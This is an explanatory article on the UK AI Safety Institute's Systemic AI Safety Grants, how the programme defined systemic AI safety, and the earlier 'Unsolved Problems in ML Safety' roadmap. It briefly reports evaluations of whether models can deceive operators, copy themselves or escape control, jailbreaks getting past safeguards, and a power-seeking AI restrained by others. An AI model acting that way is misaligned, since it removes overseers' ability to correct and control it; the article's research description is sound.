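# The UK AI Safety Institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants and the idea of societal resilience

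## The institute and its grants programme

The Systemic AI Safety Grants are a British government programme that funds research into how society can cope with the spread of artificial intelligence. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body whose main work is testing advanced AI models, invited applications in October 2024. In April 2025 it announced 20 projects, each with a grant of up to £200,000, on subjects including hospitals, courts, telecoms networks and wearable devices. The aim was to make society more resilient to AI risks. Resilience here means the ability of institutions, services and people to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm involving AI.

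The sums were modest for government research funding, but the AI Safety Institute wrote in *Systemic Safety Grants*, its entry on the government's grants website, that it wanted to "found a new field of research".

### A body for testing models

An AI model is the trained program inside a product such as a chatbot. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that counts as frontier one year may not count the next. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government acknowledged that the term is contested and used it loosely to mean the cutting edge of the technology. It also allowed the institute to examine narrower systems, which perform one specific task, if they had a high potential for harm.

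The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. That November the government made the Taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. It remained within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its first function was testing AI systems, and the other two were doing basic research on AI safety, partly by bringing in outside researchers, and helping governments, companies and the public exchange information.

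The government defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment of the properties of an AI system that bear on safety. The early evaluations were to cover four areas: whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or acquire a weapon; whether it might harm society more diffusely, for example through manipulation or bias; whether its safeguards would hold against a person determined to break them; and whether it could deceive its operators, copy itself or otherwise escape human control. The institute had no power to act on the results. It is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

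In May 2024, before the grants began, the institute published tests of five publicly available large language models, which produce text. Computer Weekly summarised the results in *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. All five models were highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model past its own safeguards. Several showed PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. None could carry out longer and more complex tasks without human oversight.

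In the FAQ for its *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute described model safety as work on the safety of the models themselves, such as testing them for dangerous abilities and building technical safeguards against the dangers found. Such tests are of limited use to a hospital manager, because a model can do well on all of them and still cause trouble if a whole sector depends on it and it suddenly becomes unavailable. An unreliable model, meanwhile, may do little damage in an organisation whose staff check what it produces.

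The UK government made a more general version of this argument in *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, on 22 May 2024. It wrote that the institute had so far concentrated on how models could be misused or cause inadvertent harm, but that the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate. It called work on those systems and infrastructure "systemic AI safety". As an example, it said a researcher might try to slow the spread of fake images by intervening on the platforms that carry them rather than on the models that generate them.

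The grants broadened the institute's remit slightly less than ministers suggested. The 2023 policy paper had already listed societal impacts among the things to evaluate and acknowledged that evaluations might have fundamental limits as a way of assessing risk. The grants added money for people outside government to study the places that use AI, such as hospitals and banks, as well as the models. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, this was the first grant scheme that the institute delivered. Measurement remained its main work throughout. In November 2024, while the call for applications was still open, the AI Safety Institute described its mission as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems".

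### From Seoul to the awards

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced the programme at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK hosted jointly with the Republic of Korea. The UK government gave a budget of up to £8.5 million in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* and named two people to lead the work. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who had earlier worked at Google, would join the institute on secondment, and Christopher Summerfield was already a research director there. They would begin with about 20 exploratory or proof-of-concept grants and invite larger bids afterwards. Funders call these small, short awards seed grants, and use them to let a team test an idea before anyone commits larger sums to it.

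The call opened nearly five months later, on 15 October 2024, under a new Labour government. Donelan had spoken of making AI safe across the whole of society. Peter Kyle, the new minister, said that his focus was on speeding up the adoption of AI to support growth and improve public services, and that the grants would help because adoption depends on public trust. This was a change of emphasis, since the May announcement had also mentioned productivity. The plan itself stayed the same. *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* gives the same total of £8.5 million, with £4 million of it for a first phase of around 20 projects.

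In May the government named two delivery partners: UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In October it instead named two parts of UKRI: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds mainly university research, and Innovate UK, which funds innovation in business. The FAQ also lists only these two. In April 2025 three Turing Institute researchers, Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell, received one of the 20 grants.

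In its call, the institute asked applicants to think two to five years ahead. It expected businesses and public services to adopt AI more widely over that period, and models to become capable of acting for their users as AI agents. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), which accompanied the call, describes agents as models that perform complex tasks on digital platforms "with limited supervision". An ordinary chatbot answers a question about train times, while an agent might also compare fares, buy the ticket and put the journey in a calendar. The institute was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive.

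Applicants had six weeks to apply. The table combines the timetable in the institute's grant listing with the dates UKRI gave prospective reviewers in *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024).

| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Call opens | 15 October 2024 |
| Applications close | 26 November 2024 |
| Outside reviewers score applications | 28 November to 5 December 2024 |
| Applicants learn whether they are on the shortlist | By mid-December 2024 |
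| Shortlisted teams send detailed budgets | By 9 January 2025 |
| Expert panel assesses the shortlist | Early January 2025 |
| Final decision | By mid-January 2025 |
| Projects start | 5 February 2025 |

The October press release gave a slightly later date for the decision, the end of January. The institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, announced the winners on its blog on 3 April 2025, eight weeks after the planned start. *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* gave no start date for the projects and said only that they would produce insights over the next 12 months, so it is unclear whether they began late. The May guidance had been titled "fast grants", but the list of winners came more than ten months after it. The formal competition took up a little over half of that time.

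### Who could apply, and on what terms

Teams could apply for up to £200,000 to spend over 12 months. The team leader had to work for an organisation in the UK that could receive UKRI funding, or for a non-academic body eligible for government subsidy, such as a company. Applicants could be at any career stage and from any discipline, and the institute said it particularly valued teams that brought together universities, industry and civil society. Outside organisations could take part as paid subcontractors or as project partners, which the funders expected to contribute money or help in kind.

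Researchers abroad could join as co-leads if they made a major intellectual contribution, but they could not take over if the British leader stepped down. No more than 30% of a project's cost could go to international partners, which comes to £60,000 on a full grant. UKRI would pay the whole sum to the British organisation, which would pass on the foreign share and be responsible for the checks on the foreign partner. Only two of the 20 winning projects list an organisation outside the UK. One, led from Oxford, includes McGill University and Mila, both in Montreal, and the other, led from Southampton, includes Queensland University of Technology.

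Each person could lead only one application, though a lead could also co-lead one other. The official documents conflict on how many applications an institution could lead. The FAQ sets no limit on applications from one host, while the grant listing limited applicants to one bid as lead organisation. The results fit the FAQ, since Oxford leads three of the winning projects and Edinburgh and King's College London lead two each.

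A rough budget was enough for the initial application. Only shortlisted teams had to supply a detailed budget, information about their partners, and information for background checks. This suited a programme that hoped to attract applicants who do not normally seek government funding for AI safety. Besides funding, winners could expect continuing support, computing resources where a project needed them, and access to a community of experts in AI and in particular sectors, according to a notice of the *Systemic AI Safety Grants* from C2D3, the University of Cambridge's data science centre.

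In return, the funders wanted the results shared openly. Researchers keep the intellectual property in what they make, but they must make every reasonable effort to share the knowledge with the public and must release any software under an open source licence, which lets others use and modify it. UKRI can agree exceptions in writing. These conditions are familiar to university groups but a real disadvantage for companies, because competitors can use the software that the grant paid for. The institute insisted on openness because it wanted governments and others to be able to adopt new tools quickly.

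### How 300 applications became 20 projects

Universities, businesses and non-profit organisations submitted more than 300 applications. EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the assessment. They first sent the applications to more than 150 reviewers from outside both UKRI and the institute, whose scores reduced the field to 82. A panel of experts then judged the remaining applications on merit and potential impact. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group and a member of EPSRC, chaired the panel. The panel made recommendations, but the institute made the final choice of 20, in line with what the FAQ calls the programme's objectives.

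At most 27% of applications reached the shortlist, and 24% of those won funding, so fewer than 7% of all applications succeeded.

For the first cut, UKRI told reviewers to expect about three hours of work each. If 150 people gave three hours each, the 300 applications would have received an average of an hour and a half of reading, or half an hour from each of three readers. These are planned hours, and some reviewers may have spent longer. The award announcement does not give the number of readers per application. *A year in metascience (2025)*, by the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how research funding works, examined how consistently reviewers scored applications in a different UKRI exercise, in which applicants reviewed each other. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. If reviewers of the systemic safety applications agreed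 no better than that, a different set of readers would have produced a noticeably different shortlist.

One response to this problem is partial randomisation. Reviewers score applications as usual, the best go through, the weakest are rejected, and a lottery decides among the good applications near the cut-off, where small differences in score mean little. In the FAQ, the funders reserved the right to use this method when drawing up the shortlist, but whether they did is unconfirmed. The award announcement attributes the shortlist to the external reviewers and does not mention a lottery. The Metascience Unit reported simulations and trials of the method at UKRI and judged the evidence too weak to call it a highly effective tool, but its summary does not identify the competitions involved.

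Information is also missing about the last step. The institute chose from the panel's recommendations with its own objectives in mind, so the 20 winners may not have been the panel's top 20. The institute described the result as a diverse portfolio, and a funder trying to map a new field has good reason to cover a range of subjects instead of funding five excellent projects on the same one. But without the panel's rankings, outsiders can't tell how much the aim of balance changed the list.

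Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects. The other three leaders are the Turing Institute, the science and research centre of the Health and Safety Executive (Britain's regulator of workplace safety) and Newton's Tree, which leads a project on the use of language models in clinics. One purpose of the grants was to fund groups that the institute knew little about or had underestimated. A group at a famous university can still be new to an institute that mainly tests models, so the three Oxford projects may fit this purpose even though Oxford itself is well known.

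The 20 grants were capped at £200,000 each, so they could cost at most £4 million, or 47% of the £8.5 million. The total may have been lower, but the announcement does not break the spending down by project. At least £4.5 million remained for later phases, for which the institute and UKRI had promised "more substantial awards". At £500,000 each, £4.5 million would pay for only nine grants.

### What would count as success

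In *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the AI Safety Institute set three goals for phase one: to gain an initial understanding of the risks of deploying frontier AI in key sectors, to widen the community of researchers working on the subject, and to find some promising countermeasures to promote in later phases. The FAQ gives two primary criteria for judging the outcome. Phase one should identify promising directions for the larger grants of phase two, and it should lead to a shared understanding of systemic AI safety among the grantees and beyond.

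Neither criterion requires any hospital, bank or power grid to be safer at the end of the 12 months, which is reasonable for seed grants. A team with £200,000 and a year can build a prototype or map a set of risks, but requiring a measurable fall in risk across a sector would have encouraged applicants to overpromise. The weakness is that the FAQ gives no measure of "shared understanding", so the institute would have to judge for itself whether the grantees had reached one. To help them do so, it required them to attend regular meetings, present work in progress and stay in touch with programme officers.

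The other criterion is more awkward, because a promising direction for a larger grant is worth most if somebody then awards that grant. The institute said it expected to draw on the results of phase one when deciding what to fund in phase two. It said only that more information would follow on how grantees could get phase two funding.

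## How the 2024 call defined systemic AI safety

The government and its partners published several definitions of systemic AI safety between May and October 2024. All of them extend safety work beyond the AI model to the places where people use it, but they differ on whether the aim is to adapt to AI, reduce its risks or protect particular things from it.

### How the wording changed

The first version of the definition appeared on 22 May 2024 in a UK government press release, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. In this version, the new field would study how to mitigate AI's impacts "at a societal level" and how institutions, systems and infrastructure can adapt to the changes AI has brought about. The press release gave deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and cyberattacks as examples of risks. The definition isn't limited to harm, since a society may also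 have to adapt to changes it welcomes.

The guidance that the UK government issued the same day focuses more firmly on harm. It describes AI safety in general as protecting society from present and future harms from AI, and states that this requires a "systems-focused approach". According to the guidance, the government wanted the research to begin before developers built and deployed more advanced models. The government would prioritise applications offering practical approaches to "significant systemic risks", but the guidance does not define a systemic risk.

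When the call opened in October, the AI Security Institute, then still the AI Safety Institute, wrote on its blog that systemic AI safety aims to understand and mitigate "the broader societal risks associated with AI deployment". The definition thus focuses on the stage at which people put a model to use. The list of priority areas immediately after it is confusing because it includes tests for dangerous capabilities, which belong to model safety. In the next sentence, the institute writes that it is "now expanding" its focus to systemic impact, so the list probably describes its existing work and was misplaced.

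The AI Safety Institute defined systemic AI safety most clearly in the FAQ, as an effort to protect societies and their key infrastructure against the current or future dangers of deploying AI. UKRI gave prospective reviewers a similar definition that added a second purpose, "to enable its benefits".

The FAQ is fairly clear about what should be protected: the economy, critical national infrastructure, and sectors including education, media, law and health. The risks include deliberate misuse and unintended failures. The definition sets no time limit, but the call's scope covers only the next two to five years. The October post mentions technical solutions, guidelines, monitoring, information sharing and new forms of governance as means of protection, and the FAQ adds regulation.

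The texts are less clear about who should do the safeguarding. Researchers would supply the knowledge and tools, and the institute "and its partners" would use them. A hospital or a bank would have to do much of the work itself, yet the texts give such organisations no particular role. One suggested project was to find out who makes decisions and owns the risks when health services adopt AI, so the institute evidently considered this an open question.

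The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and places duties on the companies that provide those models. The British call focuses on the hospitals, banks and power grids that use AI, and creates no legal duties.

### Two examples of the contrast with model safety

In its example of fake images, the government did not explain the advantage of working on platforms instead of models, which is that a social media platform can label a fake image, or slow its spread, whichever model produced it. If a developer trains an image generator to refuse requests for a fake photograph of a politician, that has no effect on pictures from other generators.

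The institute defined the scope of the October call more precisely in *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*. It excluded fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected material) to make its output more factual, but included finding ways to build users' trust in legitimate digital content, even if AI output often remained unreliable. Researchers on a systemic project could therefore take a model's faults as given and study how people might cope with them.

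The other example is cyberattacks. The institute was already testing how much models could help an attacker. The AI Security Institute wrote that systemic safety involves evaluating how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such attacks and looking for ways to reduce that vulnerability, including by using frontier AI for defence. Both kinds of work are needed, because a test of a model may show that a water company should repair its defences quickly, but it can't show which of the company's systems need repair.

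There is a serious case for working on the model instead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* records the view that some harmful outputs are easiest to prevent during development. A change to a model reaches all its users, while a change to one platform does not affect the others. Critics reply that constraining models holds back useful applications and prevents little harm. According to the FAQ, the AI Safety Institute wanted to invest in both approaches, and in 2024 it had done much less on the systemic one.

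### Three kinds of research

The FAQ lists three kinds of research as within scope. The first studies how societal systems are vulnerable to frontier AI, for example whether adopting AI makes several transport systems more likely to fail at once.

Another kind of project produces data or insights that people need before they can decide what to do. The institute gave the example of chatbots that offer legal and medical advice. It said that public bodies and industry associations did not know how much people used these chatbots and had no standard way to measure how much reliance was appropriate. They also had no scenarios for how widespread use would affect the two sectors. Earlier research had concentrated on benchmarks of what models could do, such as MedQA for medicine and LegalBench for law. MedQA does not measure whether patients act on a chatbot's advice when they should see a doctor.

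The last kind proposes and tests interventions. The suggestions in *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* include identifiers and activity logs for AI agents, which could help investigators trace an action to the agent that took it. They also include insurance that prices AI risks accurately, and tools that screen orders for synthetic DNA to stop people from buying the genetic material of dangerous pathogens.

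A project did not have to do all three. The May guidance invited proposals that either addressed a problem directly or improved the understanding of one. But the FAQ required successful proposals to be "actionable", so even a study of vulnerabilities had to be useful to someone who could address them.

### Where the ideas came from

The eight footnotes in the October post are the best guide to the research the institute had in mind. Three support the statement that research on AI in education, healthcare or finance has to cover people as well as technology. They cite Bogen and Winecoff's *Applying Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Governance in Practice* (2024), the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* by Curtis and colleagues (2024), and a paper from Google DeepMind.

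DeepMind's *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes evaluating AI at three levels and also uses misinformation as its illustration. A test of capability shows whether a system tends to produce false statements. Whether the statements deceive anyone depends on who uses the system and how clearly an application labels AI content, so evaluators also have to study people using it. The effect on public knowledge also depends on factors such as fact-checking organisations and the norms of news reporting. The paper examines an AI system's surroundings in order to judge the system. The call adopted this way of thinking but asked researchers to improve those surroundings.

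Two more footnotes refer to system safety, a branch of engineering concerned with accidents in complex systems such as aircraft. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies seven lessons from the engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. The central idea is that safety depends on the whole system, including its users and the rules they work under, so a reliable component does not guarantee it. Dobbe gives the example of software that predicts crime. Even if developers correct the model for bias, officers may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police too heavily, and those arrests then become data for the next model, a loop that correcting the model alone will not break. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) later drew on the same tradition in its response to the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose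 AI.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses stricter definitions from safety engineering, where safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings and security means preventing the surroundings, especially attackers, from harming the system. By these definitions, the call mixes the two. A hospital chatbot that misleads doctors is a safety problem, while a cyberattack on a power grid is a security problem for the grid.

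Khlaaf also argues that engineers can assess risk only for a defined setting. A self-driving car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets. General-purpose models come with no defined setting, and they have too many possible uses for anyone to assess their risks in general. Khlaaf proposes assessing each intended use separately. This is a good reason to study hospitals, courts and banks one at a time, as the grants later did.

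On AI agents, the post cites *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), which identifies four characteristics that make a system more of an agent. The system can reach a goal without being told how, affects the world without a human in between, acts as if pursuing a measurable objective, and plans over a long period. For example, an agent given only the topic of a literature review chooses which papers to read, a choice that someone using a search engine makes themselves. Chan and colleagues expect some of the resulting harm to be delayed and to fall on people whom nobody had considered. Tests before release may miss such harm, and the institute asked applicants which threats from agents these tests could not deal with.

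The call refers to Aviv Ovadya on the idea of using frontier AI for defence. Ovadya had helped test OpenAI's GPT-4 as a member of its "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its flaws, and he proposed "violet teaming" as a further step. Slides from the US National Academies define a violet team as one that identifies how a system might harm an institution or public good, and then supports the development of defences that use the same system. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*, Ovadya argued for doing as much of this as possible before release.

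Neither the footnotes nor the list of example projects cites *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research roadmap first posted in 2021 that had already used the term "systemic safety" in another sense. The institute may still have known of the paper, but the official texts do not connect the two meanings.

### The case for adaptation

The last footnote leads to the fullest argument for the approach. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observe that most plans for managing advanced AI try to control which capabilities developers create and who can use them. They expect this to become harder because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. By one estimate, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to another estimate,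 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A regulator that wanted to control everything above a fixed level of capability would have to watch more and more small developers, and perhaps one day private individuals.

Controls on models also fail. Some developers release models without safeguards, users can cheaply remove safeguards once they have a copy of the model, and models can leak. Even controls that work prevent good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model with no knowledge of virology is less useful to both bioterrorists and medical students.

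Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt as well. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking its existence and spread as given. They compare this to climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also build defences against the warming that happens anyway.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides the path from a model to its effects into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Controls on models apply to development and diffusion, while adaptation applies to the later steps and takes three forms. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Remedy limits the damage when an attempt does succeed.

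One of their examples, which is close to the government's own, is a terrorist group using an AI model to find weaknesses in the computers that run an electricity grid. Governments can try to avoid the attack through international agreements on prosecuting cyberterrorists. The grid's operator can defend itself by using AI to find and repair the weaknesses before the group exploits them. If the power goes off anyway, hospitals can run on backup generators, engineers who have rehearsed a restart can restore the supply sooner, and a compensation scheme can spread the cost.

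An intervention's category depends on which event the analyst treats as the initial harm. Backup power is a remedy if that harm is the failure of the grid, but a defence if it is a hospital without electricity. Bernardi and colleagues accept that the same chain of events can fit their framework in several valid ways. They offer the framework to help people think of interventions, and do not claim that their examples would work.

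They describe resilience as a society's capacity to repeatedly identify and assess risks, find and compare possible responses, put the best ones into practice, and measure the results. The three kinds of research in the FAQ follow roughly the same order, although a £200,000 grant could at most test a response on a small scale.

The main difficulty is adapting quickly enough. Britain took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI changes much faster. The paper recommends that companies release their most advanced systems in stages, to give society time to prepare. But staged release is itself a control on diffusion, so adaptation depends partly on the kind of measure whose limits the paper stresses. The evidence for adaptation is also thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely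 untested".

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) takes up the argument, citing both Bernardi and colleagues and the institute's work on societal resilience. It discusses gains in capability that come from outside the model, and recommends resilience as a complement to other forms of governance, for risks that they miss.

### Safety, confidence and growth

Peter Kyle's argument that public trust would speed up AI adoption also appears in the AI Security Institute's October post, which shares a whole sentence about this with the UK government's press release. Both texts include a commitment to legislate for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. The government therefore planned to deal with those models partly by law, while its programme for the wider society consisted of research grants.

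The economic argument is that research reduces risk, lower risk makes people more confident, confident people adopt AI, and adoption raises productivity. The texts offer no evidence for any of these steps. Research might also show that a particular use of AI is more dangerous than people had thought, in which case confidence ought to fall. Such a result would still meet the FAQ's definition, since it would help to safeguard society, but it would fit less well with UKRI's aim of enabling AI's benefits. Dobbe hopes that system safety will help organisations decide when they should not use AI at all.

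The emphasis on benefits usefully widened the scope, because the institute listed "under-reliance", the failure to use AI where it would help, as a problem alongside over-reliance. By 2025 the benefits had become the final purpose, with the AI Security Institute describing the programme as increasing resilience to AI risks "so its benefits can be fully realised".

### Does the definition exclude anything?

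The call's definition clearly excludes projects whose only aim is to improve a model, such as fine-tuning for factual accuracy. Its other limits are weaker, and the five-year horizon, for instance, is only a preference. Because the definition is based on deployment, it seems to leave out harm from earlier stages, such as from the electricity used in training, though the texts do not discuss this. The FAQ refers to frontier AI, but the suggested topics include traffic prediction and farm drones, which don't require a frontier model.

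Applicants could build AI tools as long as the tools protected something other than the model, so software to screen DNA orders qualified. A harder case would be a team that fine-tunes a hospital chatbot to admit when it is unsure, so that doctors do not rely on it too much. The call excluded fine-tuning but encouraged work to reduce overreliance. The texts do not make clear whether this project would qualify, and Weidinger and colleagues had already warned that the boundaries between their levels of evaluation are gradual.

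The call listed ten sectors and five cross-cutting themes, ranging from teaching methods to the water supply, so almost any applied study of AI in society could qualify. This breadth is a problem for a programme that hoped to found a field, because researchers who study classrooms and those who study power cuts may share no methods or measures of success. Some researchers may also relabel work they were already doing.

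In its FAQ, the AI Safety Institute described the scope as "deliberately broad" because AI might create new and significant risks in diverse ways. Its list of examples added that future risks "remain largely unknown". One of the programme's first goals was to collect ideas about which challenges AI would pose, and with a narrow call the Institute would have decided the answer in advance. Khlaaf's argument also supports a broad scope, because if risk depends on the particular use, a funder has to look at many uses.

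This is a convincing reply for a first round of small grants. It is weaker for the larger grants that were supposed to follow, since a funder with money for only a few projects has to decide which risks matter most. Other attempts to deal with society as a whole have the same difficulty. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), which proposes indicators of how well a society could cope with advanced AI, acknowledges that it still needs clearer rules on which risks to include and prioritize. The 2024 definition has no such rules, so a funder cannot use it to decide whether a threat to the courts is more urgent than a threat to the telephone network.

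## How the 2021 research roadmap defined systemic safety

The 2021 research roadmap defines "systemic safety" more narrowly than the institute's call does. In the roadmap, the term means using machine learning (ML), in which a program is trained on data instead of following written rules, to improve the surroundings of ML systems so that those systems are less likely to fail or come under the wrong control.

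In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI listed safety problems that they thought ML researchers could start on immediately. They argued against waiting, citing a report for the US Department of Defense according to which about 75% of the decisions that matter most for a system's safety come early in its development. They also pointed to the internet, which began as an academic tool designed without security in mind and still has security gaps after decades of patches.

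### The four problems

The roadmap divides safety research into four problems. Robustness means building models that withstand attacks and very unusual events. Monitoring means detecting malicious use of a model and discovering abilities that its makers did not expect. Alignment means building models that safely pursue human values, which are hard to write down as a goal. Systemic safety deals with the conditions in which people run ML systems, such as the security of the computers and the judgement of the officials in charge.

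Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the division with a wet floor. Monitoring reduces exposure to a hazard, like a warning sign that keeps people off the floor. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable, just as young adults are less likely than elderly people to hurt themselves badly if they slip. Systemic safety is meant to remove hazards in a system's surroundings, as a fan does when it dries the floor.

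Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) later expressed this as an equation in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. They distinguish inherent hazards, such as the dangerous chemicals in a chemical plant, from systemic hazards, which come from the wider organisation and society, such as bad management. Alignment reduces a model's inherent hazards, while systemic safety reduces systemic hazards and can also lower exposure and vulnerability to them.

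Hendrycks and Mazeika add a version of the equation that divides the risk by people's ability to cope. They warn that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a powerful AI system. Recovery plans would then be useless, and all protection would have to come from prevention.

### Why the surroundings matter

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that ML systems are more likely to fail or be misdirected when the larger context is "insecure or turbulent". For example, someone may hack the computer a model runs on, or a frightened commander may give the model the wrong task. The paper adds that ML researchers have skills that could make this context safer, so some of them should use ML to do so.

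Under the resulting definition, a hazard counts only if it could decisively cause ML systems to fail or be misdirected, and the remedy has to use ML. Training hospital staff to work through a power cut would meet neither condition. The roadmap's appendix has a column for "institutional and societal risks", but it too is limited to institutions that decisively affect ML systems.

It is easy to accept that an ML system's surroundings affect its safety, but the case for using ML to fix problems there is less well supported. Those problems may have simpler solutions, such as a better password policy or a clearer chain of command, and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does not argue that ML would work better.

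### Machine learning for cybersecurity

ML systems run alongside ordinary software, which has flaws. An attacker who finds one might take control of an autonomous system without tampering with its model. Attackers might also steal a model that its owner had judged unsuitable for release.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expected ML to help attackers. Hacking takes specialised skill, but many more people could do it if they could fine-tune a leading model for the task. Defenders normally try to make an attack take more effort than it is worth, which stops working once attackers can choose among many methods that take almost no effort. Hendrycks and colleagues called the severity of this risk speculative, but noted that neural networks were quickly learning to write code while very little research applied them to security.

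Some of the proposed tools would be used before an attack to search code for flaws, feed programs unexpected inputs to see what breaks, and eventually write the repairs. Others would be used during an attack to spot intruders, impersonators and disguised malicious code, or to detect a program sending data when it should not. ML might also predict the next phase of an attack. The roadmap suggests judging such warnings by how early they come, how many are false, how many attacks they miss and how well they are explained.

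The roadmap recommended that researchers keep to techniques that are clearly defensive. This is difficult even for the items on its own list, since a tool that finds flaws in code can help attackers as well as the code's owner. Hendrycks and Mazeika later tried to define the boundary more clearly by including threat detectors and excluding automated penetration testers, which break into a system to find its weak points.

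Part of the argument goes beyond the definition, because a cyberattack on a power grid hurts the people who depend on the grid whether or not any ML system fails. The roadmap treats such attacks as a threat to international security. Hendrycks and Mazeika connect them to AI risk by arguing that large automated cyberattacks could lead to political turmoil and conflict between great powers, which would give countries a reason to develop devastating weapons, including AI weapons. Each step is possible, but there are so many that nobody can say how much a better malware detector would reduce the final risk.

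In June 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, which lists research areas and objections to each, though they did not necessarily share the objections. One objection to the cybersecurity work is that particular ML models may need protection from theft, but better security in general wouldn't help prevent the worst outcomes. Someone who accepts this objection would still support work on protecting models, but not work on protecting power grids.

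### Machine learning for better decisions

Hendrycks and colleagues called their other direction speculative. They argued that a reliable ML system does not keep people safe if the institution directing it makes bad decisions. Their example was the Cold War, when nuclear weapons were a dependable technology but misunderstandings and political turbulence brought humanity close to catastrophe several times. The most important decisions come during crises, and they expected future crises to be just as risky, with armed forces adopting ML. They therefore proposed tools to help political leaders and military command centres.

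One such tool would make forecasts. Human forecasters estimate the probability of events in the coming months or years, such as the spread of a disease, and receive scores for accuracy and calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. An ML system could combine more sources, work faster and be free of party loyalties. Researchers could test it by giving it only data from before a pivotal historical event and checking whether it predicts the event.

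Another tool would point out what the decision-makers had overlooked. It could find similar past situations and supply base rates (how often a given kind of event normally happens). Later versions might identify who has a stake in a decision, suggest alternatives and note the trade-offs. Unlike a forecast, which refines the estimate of a known risk, such a tool might uncover a risk that nobody had thought to estimate.

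The Cold War is good evidence that a technology can work as designed and still be very dangerous. It is weaker evidence that forecasting software would help, because the close calls do not show that leaders with better probability estimates would have acted differently. Hendrycks and colleagues also saw a danger that leaders might rely on the software too much, or take bigger risks because they had a forecast.

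Hendrycks and Woodside cite a stronger version of this worry from the writer Nassim Taleb, who argues that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more exposed to rare, extreme events. They also report that a proper test of a forecasting system would need decades of historical data. Crises on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis are so rare that good answers to hundreds of ordinary questions might not show how a system would perform in the next one.

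The research could also speed up AI in general, since prediction is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the area tentative for this reason. They wrote that it would be less fruitful for safety if researchers could not easily avoid such side effects.

### The change of name and the addition of cooperation

The roadmap's fourth problem was called "External Safety" in the 2021 versions and "Systemic Safety" in the April 2022 revision, though people who cite the roadmap often date the second term to 2021. Hendrycks still used the older name in a comment on the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, where he described the category as technical research for reducing "governance" risks. The category included the same two directions, cybersecurity and decision-making, under both names.

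The confusion is understandable, because people now associate the later name with the whole paper. Hendrycks (2023) listed Systemic Safety as the paper's fourth area in his summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote only that using ML to help cooperation "may emerge as a research area", although cooperation is sometimes listed as a third direction in the roadmap. They described their section as non-exhaustive and mentioned tools to help regulators audit the ML industry as another possible addition.

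Cooperation became a full item, called "Cooperative AI", in the June 2022 lists by Hendrycks and Mazeika and by Hendrycks and Woodside. The ML Safety website, whose introduction repeats the roadmap's opening almost word for word, also lists it under Systemic Safety. None of these lists includes the auditing tools.

Cooperative AI aims to make failures of cooperation rarer and less severe, both between people and AI systems and among AI systems. Researchers might build AI agents that tend to help strangers and return favours, or reputation systems that agents can use to decide whom to trust. Hendrycks and Woodside hoped that a group of cooperating AI systems could restrain one that was trying to gain power. This would work only if the group were stronger than that system.

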